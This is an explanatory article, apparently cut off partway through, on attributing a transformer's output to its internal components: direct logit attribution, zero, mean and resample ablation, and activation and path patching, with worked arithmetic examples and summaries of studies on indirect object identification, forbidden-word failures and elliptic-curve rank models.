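# Attributing a Transformer's Output to Its Internal Components

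## The parts of a transformer and what it means for one to drive the output

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. Given a stretch of text, it produces a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Component attribution is a family of methods that trace one of those scores back to the internal parts of the network that produced it. These methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. A *component* is any internal part that receives its own attribution score. It can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a feature that researchers have extracted from the network's activity by further training.

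Attribution is possible because a transformer's parts add their outputs together, so a score at the end of the network is nearly a sum with one term per part. However, a rescaling step near the end makes each term depend on the others. Some parts also take other parts' outputs as input, so a part with a tiny term of its own may still determine what the others contribute.

### From tokens to logits

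The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, mostly English words and pieces of words. The model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table (the embedding) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version and one that researchers still often study, these vectors have 768 entries.

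The vector at each position then passes through twelve layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and a layer affects later layers only through what it adds to the stream and what they read from it.

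Each layer has two blocks. The attention block contains twelve *attention heads*, which move information between positions. At a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their streams, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the given position's stream. Programmers usually write the block so that it joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one slice per head and summing the heads' separate outputs gives exactly the same result, which justifies giving each head its own score.

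The other block is the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It consists of *neurons*, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each neuron takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its input weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get a number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector of output weights by this activation and adds the result to the stream. An MLP's output is therefore also a sum, but because of the nonlinear function, a neuron's activation can't be neatly divided into contributions from earlier components.

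After the last layer, the stream at the final position is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\Big(m_l + \sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{l,h}\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ the output of that layer's MLP. Leaving constant bias vectors aside, that makes 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms. Splitting the MLPs into neurons replaces the last twelve terms with 36,864.

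Two steps turn this vector into scores. A *final normalisation* rescales it, and the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one vector $U_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, converts it into one number per token, the *logit*. In the simpler of the two common forms of normalisation, RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \Big(\gamma \odot \frac{x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma}\Big)\cdot U_t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries of $x_{\text{final}}$, $\gamma$ is a vector of learned gains, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average entry first and adds a learned constant at the end. If $\sigma$ were constant, the logit would be an exact sum of contributions from the individual terms. But $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, so a change to one component slightly rescales the contribution of every other. In *The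 Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) freeze $\sigma$ at its value from the original run, which makes the logits linear in the components' outputs.

The *logit lens* was introduced in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020). It multiplies the stream partway through a transformer by the model's own unembedding matrix. In GPT-2, the middle layers often already yielded sensible guesses at the next token, which later layers refined. The logit lens projects the sum of all the contributions to the stream so far. Elhage and colleagues focused instead on the individual contributions, since each head's or neuron's output can be projected separately to see its effect on the logits. The logit lens is unreliable on some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it gives no interpretable predictions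 before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and proposes training a small correction for each layer.

### Logit differences and the running example

The *softmax* function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Two lines of algebra show that only differences between logits matter:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}} = \frac{e^{\ell_t + c}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s + c}} \quad \text{for any constant } c$$

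$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \ell_a - \ell_b$$

A component that adds 2 to every logit doesn't change the output probabilities, even though it contributes 2 to each logit. Researchers therefore usually explain a *logit difference*, the logit of one token minus the logit of a chosen alternative. McGrath and colleagues similarly subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from a token's logit.

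Consider the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Alice". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced sentences of this type as a test case under the name *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Alice is the indirect object, Bob is the subject, and the correct answer is whichever name the last clause does not repeat as its subject. All the names are single tokens, so one logit difference captures the choice:

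$$\ell_{\text{Alice}} - \ell_{\text{Bob}} = \Big(\gamma \odot \frac{x_{\text{final}}}{\sigma}\Big)\cdot (U_{\text{Alice}} - U_{\text{Bob}})$$

Across 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name and gave that name the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. Yet the correct name's average probability was only 49%, with most of the rest going to tokens that were neither name. The logit difference doesn't measure the probability of those other tokens, so a component that raises both names' logits by the same amount makes "Alice" more likely but still scores zero. We can use the logit difference to explain why the model produces Alice rather than Bob, but we need a different measure to explain why it produces a name at all. *Reading Task Failure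 Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, perhaps because it required the correct name to outscore the entire vocabulary rather than just the other name.

Many methods also need a *counterfactual prompt*, a second prompt that matches the first except in the property under study. An obvious choice here is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a drink to", which differs by one token and changes the right answer to "Bob". Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the same template, as in "Carol and Dan went to the store. Erin gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and no single answer stands out.

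The two choices reveal different components. Suppose a head detects only that *a* name has occurred twice. Its output is the same for both prompts in the Alice–Bob pair, so swapping that output between them changes nothing and the head looks irrelevant. A comparison with the three-name prompt reveals its role. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with capital cities. Transferring internal values from a prompt about Italy's capital into one about France's can show which components separate "Rome" from "Paris", but not which ones establish that the answer is a city.

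### Readouts other than logits

The *readout* is the number we want to explain. It can be a logit, but another common choice is the output of a *linear probe*. A linear probe is a direction $w$ that researchers fit to the residual stream $x$ at some layer, so that the dot product $w \cdot x$ predicts a property of the text. For example, they might fit a probe at the second "Bob" to predict whether the current name has appeared before.

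Since the stream at that layer is still a sum, the probe's score splits into one term per component, just as a logit does:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot x_0 + \sum_i w \cdot c_i$$

where the $c_i$ are the outputs of all the heads and MLPs up to the layer where the probe sits. Later components contribute nothing, and a probe that takes the raw stream as its input avoids the normalisation problem altogether. The price is a weaker link to behaviour. The logits are the model's output by construction, whereas a probe is an outsider's measuring device and, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, detects correlations rather than causal variables. An attribution may explain perfectly which heads produce the probe's score while the model makes no use of that direction at all.

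### Direct, indirect and total effects

A component can drive the readout in the sense that its term in the sum is large, or in the sense that the readout would change a great deal if the component had produced a different output. The two can differ because a head's output reaches the end of the network by many routes. Some of it stays in the stream unchanged until the unembedding, and some of it alters what later heads and neurons compute.

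McGrath and colleagues borrow their definitions from the statistics of causal inference. In each case one replaces a component's output with some other value and records how the readout changes. What varies is how much of the network may respond. Take a toy model in which head A adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later neuron B, which reads A's output, adds 1.5 times as much as A does, namely 3. The readout is 5. Now set A's output to zero:

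| Effect | What reaches the readout from A | What later components do | Toy readout | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | the replacement | respond to the replacement | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 |
| Direct | the replacement | keep their original values | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 |
| Indirect | the original | respond to the replacement | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 |

The direct and indirect drops add up to the total drop because the readout is a sum. This holds however nonlinear B is, as long as the normalisation factor stays frozen. The two drops can have opposite signs. If B's contribution grew when A was removed, the total effect would be smaller than the direct effect. Components in real models sometimes compensate in this way, which is called *self-repair*.

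*Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that map items to their successors, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", describes a simple way to measure all three effects. The total effect is measured by replacing the head's output and letting the rest of the model run with the replacement. For the direct effect, the model runs normally, and the new output replaces the old one only at the end of the residual stream. For the indirect effect, the model runs with the replacement in place, and the original output is restored at the end of the stream.

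Only components working at the last position can have a direct effect on the next token, because anything computed at an earlier position reaches the last one only through an attention head. In the IOI prompt, a head that detects at the second "Bob" that the name is a repeat has zero direct effect on the choice after "to", even if the answer depends heavily on it. A component's direct effect also depends on its layer. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. Replacing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, while for the last layers only the direct effect was appreciable. Ranking layers by direct effect alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the early layers hardly mattered.

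Papers use "direct" differently. Wang and colleagues call a path "direct" if it avoids other attention heads, even when it runs through MLPs. McGrath and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a direct effect passes through no later component of any kind. We use the stricter definition below.

### Choosing what to put in a component's place

*Ablation* means replacing a component's output to see what happens, and every effect in the table depends on the replacement. The simplest choice is *zero ablation*, which sets the output to a vector of zeros, as if the component were missing. But zero is no more neutral to the model than any other value. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. They suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant background, so removing it would disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task.

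*Mean ablation* replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, writes a head's output as $\mu + \delta(x)$, an average plus a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. The choice of reference set matters because the average preserves information that the prompts share. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over their three-name prompts. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve information about grammar.

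*Resample ablation* replaces a component's output with its actual output on another prompt. Papers use the term differently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses it only when the other prompt is drawn at random and uses "counterfactual ablation" when that prompt is a matched partner, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample" for the matched case. Below, "resample ablation" covers both. The replacement is an output the model does produce, but a single one may be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts and saw large variation between them, though on average the ablated layer's own contribution fell to about zero, as intended.

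The choice of replacement can change a head's score considerably. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the Alice-minus-Bob difference on the running example, an average of 0.5 over the reference prompts, and −2.0 on the counterfactual prompt, where Bob is the right answer. Its direct effect is a drop of 2.0 under zero ablation, 1.5 under mean ablation, and 4.0 when the replacement comes from the counterfactual prompt. All three scores are valid, but they compare the head's contribution with different baselines: no contribution, its average contribution, and its contribution when Bob is the right answer.

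Papers still differ in the type of ablation they use. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation as an aggressive test of what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely, partly because mean ablation often separated its groups of heads only weakly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

### What "sparse" can describe

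The word *sparse* has at least three meanings in this literature, and an attribution can be sparse in one sense but not the others.

An attribution can be a table of scores for all components or a list of the important ones. Wang and colleagues produced a complete table when they measured the effect of every head at the final position on the logit difference. Their final explanation, however, was a list of 26 heads, covering 1.1% of all combinations of a head and a token position. Anything left off the list counts as unimportant, even if it had a small score.

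It can also describe how concentrated the scores are, though how to calculate this is open to dispute. Suppose two components contribute +4 and +3 to a readout, a hundred others contribute +0.1 each, and another hundred contribute −0.1 each. The net total is 7, and the two large components are enough to cover 90% of it. The absolute values add up to 27, and covering 90% of that takes 175 components. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) finds a large gap of this kind in eighteen language models. Counted by absolute contribution, a single prediction rests on between three thousand and two hundred thousand neurons and attention channels (a channel is one coordinate of a head's output). Counted against the net, it rests on dozens. In Oskin's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small and about 46,000 such units, 53 of them carry 90% of a prediction by the net count.

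Oskin argues that the net count is right because the contributions that cancel only maintain the residual stream and are not part of the answer. That may be true of most of them, but it is not true of every opposing contribution in every task. Wang and colleagues found heads that consistently write *against* the correct name, and replacing their output sharply raises the logit difference.

Finally, "sparse" can describe the units. The subtitle of *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* calls the study a "sparse-feature audit", meaning that only a few of the learned features are active on any given input. A table of these features can still be complete, with a score for every one.

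From here on, *sparse* and *dense* describe only the form of an attribution. A sparse attribution lists a small set of components and treats the rest as unimportant, while a dense attribution gives every component a score. *Concentration* is how unequally the components share the total, and a dense attribution can have a lot of it or very little.

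## Computing direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution (DLA) scores each component by the amount its output adds directly to a logit or logit difference, excluding any effect through later components. A single run of the model is enough to score every component, because the method only splits up a sum that the run has already computed.

### The derivation

In the running example, the readout is the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob". We write the residual stream at the last position as $x = \sum_i c_i$, with one term for the embedding, one for each head and MLP, and one for the model's constant bias vectors.

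Many models add a fixed vector after each attention block and each MLP, and these vectors go into the bias term. Each head may also add a constant to the vectors it averages. Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, this constant comes through the average unchanged, whatever the head attends to. According to the documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, TransformerLens, a software library that many researchers use for this work, moves these constants out of the heads and into the bias of the whole layer. A head's score then depends only on what it reads from the prompt.

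The formula for the logit difference multiplies $x$ by the gains $\gamma$ and takes the dot product with $U_{\text{Alice}} - U_{\text{Bob}}$. We get the same result if we apply the gains to the other side of the dot product, which gives a single *readout direction*:

$$d = \gamma \odot (U_{\text{Alice}} - U_{\text{Bob}})$$

Substituting the sum for $x$ gives

$$\ell_{\text{Alice}} - \ell_{\text{Bob}} = \frac{x \cdot d}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot d}{\sigma}$$

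The DLA score of component $i$ is its term in the last sum, $c_i \cdot d / \sigma$. Every score uses the scale $\sigma$ from the actual run, so the scores add up exactly to the logit difference.

GPT-2's LayerNorm requires two adjustments. First, it subtracts the average entry of $x$ from each entry before rescaling. Subtracting the average entry of $d$ from each entry of $d$ has the same effect on the dot product, so we can do that once instead of adjusting every component. Second, LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector $\beta$ at the end, which contributes $\beta \cdot (U_{\text{Alice}} - U_{\text{Bob}})$ on every prompt.

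A quick way to test the code is to compare the sum of the scores with the model's logit difference. A mismatch usually means that a bias is missing or the scale is wrong. One easy mistake is to normalise each component's output separately. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* explains that the scale is computed from the whole residual stream, so the library stores it during the run and applies it to every component.

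### A worked example

The table shows a model whose residual stream has only two entries, with readout direction $d = (3, 1)$ and no biases. The four outputs sum to $(2, 2)$, whose root mean square is 2. Dividing by this scale gives the embedding a score of $(1 \times 3 + 0 \times 1)/2 = 1.5$, and we calculate the other scores in the same way. The last two columns show what happens if we remove one component, leave the others unchanged and recompute the scale.

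| Component | Output | DLA score | Readout without it | Drop in readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 3.16 | 0.84 |
| Head A | (0.5, 2) | 1.75 | 4.24 | −0.24 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 4.47 | −0.47 |
| MLP | (1.5, −1) | 1.75 | 2.09 | 1.91 |

The scores add up to 4, which matches the readout we get by normalising $(2, 2)$ to $(1, 1)$ and taking the dot product with $(3, 1)$.

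Without head B, the stream is $(3, 1)$ and its dot product with $d$ is 10. The root mean square of $(3, 1)$ is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the readout is about 4.47. If the scale had stayed at 2, the readout would have risen to 5, as expected from head B's score of −1. This model can't produce a readout of 5, because normalisation fixes the length of the stream and $(3, 1)$ already points exactly along the readout direction, so 4.47 is the maximum.

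The discrepancy is worse for head A. Its score is 1.75, but removing it raises the readout slightly. Its output is long and points well away from the readout direction, so it increases the scale that divides the other components' contributions. This lowers the readout slightly more than the head's own contribution raises it.

If $L$ is the original readout, $C$ a component's score and $\sigma'$ the recomputed scale, the drop in the readout is

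$$C + \Big(1 - \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\Big)(L - C)$$

The second term is the error from treating the score as the effect of removal. It is small when removing the component hardly changes the scale, and for a given change in scale it is proportional to the readout that remains. The main reason to use frozen-scale scores is that they divide the full readout of 4 among the components, whereas the drops in the table add up to only about 2.

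### How much the frozen scale matters in real models

Each component in the example makes up a large part of the stream, but a single head in GPT-2 small is one of more than 150 terms. According to *further comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, treating the scale as constant is therefore mostly safe, except for a circuit that accounts for a sizeable fraction of the stream's length.

In practice, the error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares each head's DLA score with the exact effect of subtracting the head's output from the final stream. Across all heads in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The readout was the logit of the correct token. The figure could be quite different for a logit difference, because the error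 depends on the size of the remaining readout.

The same study then removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 by fine-tuning, which reduced the gap to zero. The average prediction loss of GPT-2 small rose only from 2.79 to 2.88 on one of the test sets. However, the models without LayerNorm were overconfident. Exact scores for a modified model also aren't necessarily right for the original.

The overall pattern of the scores may be right even when their size is wrong. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. It projects the outputs of individual neurons onto the logits for the possible years, then measures the neurons' direct effects by intervention. The two methods gave essentially identical results except in magnitude.

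Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons", which write mostly in directions that the unembedding barely reads. Suppose we add a neuron with output $(-1, 3)$ to the two-entry model. This output is at right angles to $(3, 1)$, so its DLA score is zero. But the stream becomes $(1, 5)$, the scale rises from 2 to about 3.6, and the readout falls from 4 to 2.2. In this way, an entropy neuron can make a model less confident without favouring any token. The LayerNorm study found that ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium increased loss, but had no effect once LayerNorm was removed.

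Studies define a direct effect differently. *Confidence Regulation Neurons* excludes the change in scale, so under its definition DLA measures the direct effect of zero ablation exactly. The LayerNorm study includes the change, as do McGrath and colleagues, so under their definition DLA only approximates the direct effect.

### Splitting a head by source token

A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its score splits into one term per source token $t$:

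$$\frac{c_h \cdot d}{\sigma} = \sum_t \alpha_{h,t}\, \frac{(W_h v_{h,t}) \cdot d}{\sigma}$$

Here $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention weight, $v_{h,t}$ is the vector the head computes from the stream at position $t$, and $W_h$ is the head's slice of the attention block's output matrix.

Suppose head A in the worked example gives 80% of its attention to "Alice" and 20% to "Bob", and the vectors $W_h v_{h,t}$ for the two names are $(1, 2)$ and $(-1.5, 2)$. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives $(0.8, 1.6)$ and $(-0.3, 0.4)$, which sum to head A's output of $(0.5, 2)$. The contributions are 2 from "Alice" and −0.25 from "Bob", for a total of 1.75. Someone looking only at the attention weights would conclude that "Alice" matters four times as much as "Bob", and would not see that their contributions have opposite signs.

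Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) introduced this extension in *Summing Up The Facts* to study how models recall facts. They gave the open model Pythia-2.8b 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they compared the contribution from the subject ("The Colosseum") with the contribution from the relation ("is in the country of"). They called a head a subject head or a relation head if that contribution was on average more than ten times the other, and a mixed head otherwise. Subject heads raise the logits of facts about the subject, even irrelevant ones. On a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, for instance, a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball" significantly. On prompts about countries, relation heads raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads do both, which an unsplit score would not show.

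The cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge. Also, a source token only identifies a position in the stream. Earlier layers may have copied information about the Colosseum to the position of "country" before a late head reads it, and the method would attribute that information to the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found signs of such copying and warn that the split could be misleading in longer prompts.

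*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores each head at each position to find heads that retrieve information from a prompt without copying it word for word. Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the relevant passage and copy from it, so they missed heads that transform the information.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to make chatbots follow their system prompt. Developers write this prompt to take priority over the user's messages, but models often follow the user when the two conflict. For each head, Zeng and colleagues separately add up the contributions from the system prompt and from the user's conflicting instruction to the logit of the first token that the model would otherwise produce. Where the user's instruction contributes more, they strengthen the vectors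 that the head reads from the system prompt and weaken those from the user's instruction. In one test, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation. Omitting the scale $\sigma$ can't change which instruction contributes more, since it would divide both contributions, but omitting the gains could.

### Splitting an MLP, and using a probe

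An MLP's score splits into one term per neuron, plus a constant for the bias. If neuron $n$ has activation $h_n$ and output weights $w_n$, its score is

$$h_n\, \frac{w_n \cdot d}{\sigma}$$

The MLP in the worked example could consist of two neurons, one with activation 2 and output weights $(1, 0)$, and the other with activation 0.5 and output weights $(-1, -2)$. Their outputs are $(2, 0)$ and $(-0.5, -1)$, which contribute 3 and −1.25 and sum to the MLP's 1.75. A moderate score for a whole MLP can result from larger neuron scores that partly cancel. According to TransformerLens, storing the output vector of every neuron takes a great deal of memory. DLA doesn't require this, because for each neuron $w_n \cdot d$ is a single number that we can calculate once and multiply by the activation on each prompt.

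A linear probe's score splits the same way, with the probe's weight vector $w$ in place of $d$. If the probe reads the raw stream, there is no scale to divide by. Suppose a probe with $w = (1, 2)$ sits just before the MLP in the worked example. The embedding contributes 1, head A 4.5 and head B 1, which add up to the probe's score of 6.5. Any probe bias is a separate constant. If the probe reads a normalised stream, we need to freeze the scale at that layer.

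### Choosing the tokens and the prompts

The direction $d$ determines which question the scores answer. For a single logit it is $\gamma \odot U_{\text{Alice}}$. For a *centred logit*, which is the token's logit minus the average over the vocabulary, it is $\gamma \odot (U_{\text{Alice}} - \bar{U})$, where $\bar{U}$ is the average of all the unembedding vectors. Three imaginary components show how much this matters:

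| What the component does | Alice's logit | Centred logit | Alice minus Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every token | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 3 to every first name | 3 | about 3 | 0 |
| Adds 1 to Alice and −1 to Bob | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The component in the last row contributes least to the single logit, but it is the only one of the three that helps to choose between the names. The component in the first row has no effect on the output probabilities, and TransformerLens centres the unembedding by default to remove contributions like this. Centring leaves logit differences unchanged because the average cancels out.

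A token's logit can also be compared with the average over a subset of tokens, instead of the whole vocabulary or a single alternative. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studies how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, subtracts either the average over the vocabulary or the average over the possible answers. When the average over the possible answers is subtracted, a component that raises the logits of all the answer letters equally scores zero.

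The alternative token, or *foil*, is often the hardest choice. On the Colosseum prompt, with "Spain" as the foil for "Italy", relation heads would score near zero because they raise the logits of both countries. With "Rome" as the foil, the same heads could score high, while a subject head that raises both "Italy" and "Rome" might score low. Chughtai and colleagues therefore looked at many foils of both kinds, other countries and other words associated with the subject. TransformerLens recommends also looking at a component's effect on every token.

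In some tasks the foil is obvious. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses the incorrect answer to each reasoning problem. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studies sign errors in mathematics and uses the opposite sign. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calculates scores for both the original answer and the refusal token in small models that have learned to refuse some requests.

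Researchers can report scores for one prompt or average them over many. The averages still add up to the average readout, provided each prompt's scores are computed with that prompt's own scale. But a component that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half averages to zero, even though it may be the reason the answers differ. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but the resulting scores no longer add up to the average readout. Comparing a component's contributions across prompts keeps the information that both averages discard.

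The direction also has to suit the set of prompts. Suppose "Alice" is correct on half of them and "Bob" on the other half. A head that always raises Alice's logit by 1 relative to Bob's has an average score of 1 if the direction is Alice minus Bob, but 0 if it is the correct name minus the incorrect one. The second direction is usually better for explaining how the model gets the answer right, while the first reveals a fixed preference for one name.

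### What DLA credits to later components

DLA leaves a head's indirect effects out of its score and counts them in the scores of later components, even when those components merely respond to the head. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* reports that ablating some late heads in Google's Gemma changed the readout through later MLPs, even though the heads had zero DLA. A high score can also mislead, because later components may erase what a component wrote, as *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* describes, or compensate when it is missing.

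### Why models use forbidden words

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, investigated why a model often uses a word that the prompt forbids. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts with one obvious single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", and ran each with and without an instruction not to use that word. A prompt counted as a failure if the model's top-choice completion contained the forbidden word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

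Failures were more common when the model was already likely to produce the word, so Rana compared successes and failures with similar probabilities in the run without the instruction. The table shows the average contributions of the last layer to the logit of the forbidden word's first token, for prompts where that probability was at least 0.8:

| Outcome | Prompts | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
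| Success | 465 | −1.18 | +9.66 |
| Failure | 438 | −0.78 | +12.43 |

Without the instruction, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. With it, the MLP raised the forbidden word's logit more in failures, and attention lowered it less. The MLP accounts for 2.77 of the 3.17 logits that separate the groups at this layer. A difference in the normalisation scale can't explain the pattern, because a smaller scale would increase both contributions in magnitude, whereas attention's is smaller in failures.

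From DLA alone, Rana could tell where the extra contribution to the word's logit enters the final sum, but not whether the last MLP causes the failures. The MLP reads a residual stream that earlier layers have already changed, so it may only amplify a difference that arose there. Some difference was also inevitable, since a failure by definition involves a forbidden word that beat its competitors. And because the readout is an uncentred logit, part of the MLP's contribution may raise every token's logit equally and have no effect on the answer.

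Rana then intervened on 250 of the prompts, replacing the stream at the last position with its value from the run without the instruction, after one layer at a time. Replacing it after any of layers 0 to 17 (of 0 to 27) changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. In successes, the probability rose the most, by 0.38, when Rana replaced the stream after the last layer, but that replacement reproduces the other run's output, so its effect had to equal the instruction's whole effect. In failures, replacing the stream after layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15. These results support the claim that the late layers matter. But replacing only the attention output had much smaller effects, at most 0.10, and Rana didn't replace the MLP outputs separately, so the claim about the MLPs still rests on DLA.

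The study also shows why it is useful to check the arithmetic. Its first version applied the final normalisation twice in the last layer of its logit-lens calculation. Rana reran all the experiments for the revised version, which includes an automatic test that the attribution terms add up to the final logit.

### Elliptic curves

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, used DLA on much smaller models. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its *rank* describes how plentiful the solutions in fractions are. Konda trained 50 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, to distinguish curves of rank 0 from curves of rank 1. The input was 128 numbers derived from how many solutions each curve has in modular arithmetic. The models were about 99% accurate. They give their answer at an extra token that Konda placed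 before the input. There are only two possible outputs, so the readout is the logit for rank 0 minus the logit for rank 1, and there is no foil to choose.

Across the 50 models, the mean absolute contribution of the second layer's MLP was 3.2 times that of the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times that of an individual attention head. The ratio for heads overstates the MLP's advantage over the heads as a group, because each model has eight heads and their absolute contributions add up to about as much as the second layer's MLP's. Konda also reports a more informative figure, that all the heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the readout. Their contributions must therefore largely cancel or stay much the same from curve to curve, so they do little to separate the ranks directly.

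These scores justify concluding that the last MLP writes most of what distinguishes the two answers, and the result doesn't depend on a single training run. Attention is still needed, because the extra token starts out identical for every curve and an MLP processes each position separately. Any information about the curve that the last MLP uses must therefore have reached that position through an attention head.

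Konda then split the MLP into its 512 neurons and ranked them by the size of $w_n \cdot d$, the fixed part of a neuron's score. The summed contributions of the top five neurons separated the ranks barely better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.507. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen curve of rank 0 scores higher than a randomly chosen curve of rank 1, so 0.5 is chance. The top 20 neurons reached 0.956, while a probe fitted to the 20 neurons whose activations best separated the ranks reached 0.992.

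Konda interprets the gap as a flaw in how the model reads out its information. However, Konda's representative model has an AUROC of at least 0.999 when all its parts contribute, so the gap may have more to do with the ranking. A neuron's large output weight has no influence on the comparison if its activation is about the same for both kinds of curve. The full DLA score includes the activation, so the variation in that score across curves would have been a better guide.

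For the 20 neurons that did separate the ranks, the contributions added up to an average of 9.71 on curves of rank 0 and 1.19 on curves of rank 1. These neurons therefore signal rank 1 mainly by not pushing the output towards rank 0. To find out what the neurons compute, Konda had to examine their inputs rather than their outputs. A regression showed that several of them weight the input numbers almost exactly as in the Mestre–Nagao sum, a formula that number theorists use to estimate rank.

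## Using path patching to measure the effect of one route

DLA shows which components write the answer into the final sum, but not where those components got their information. To find out, researchers change something inside the network and measure how the readout changes. *Activation patching* replaces a component's whole output, while *path patching* replaces only the signal it sends along a chosen route, such as from one head to a later head.

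### Patching a whole component

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. The first run processes the original prompt and stores the components' outputs. The second processes a counterfactual prompt. The third processes the counterfactual prompt again but replaces one component's output with the value stored in the first run. Other papers call this technique causal tracing or an interchange intervention.

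In the running example, the original prompt ends with "Bob gave a drink to" and the counterfactual with "Alice gave a drink to". If restoring one head's output moves the logit difference back towards "Alice", that head carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a scale from 0, for no recovery, to 1, for full recovery:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{original}} - \text{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

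If the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the counterfactual and 0 after the patch, the score is 0.5.

When we patch a whole component, every later component responds to the change, so the score measures a total effect, and different circuits can produce the same total. For example, head A might influence the output only through a later component B, or it might write to the output directly while B also reads A's signal and amplifies or partly cancels it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching whole components can't distinguish these two structures. To tell them apart, we have to change what B receives from A without changing what A sends anywhere else.

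### Giving each route its own input

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for routes between attention heads. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended it to any set of routes from the input to the output. Their method first rewrites the network so that no two routes share an input.

Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to a running sum. Its output is

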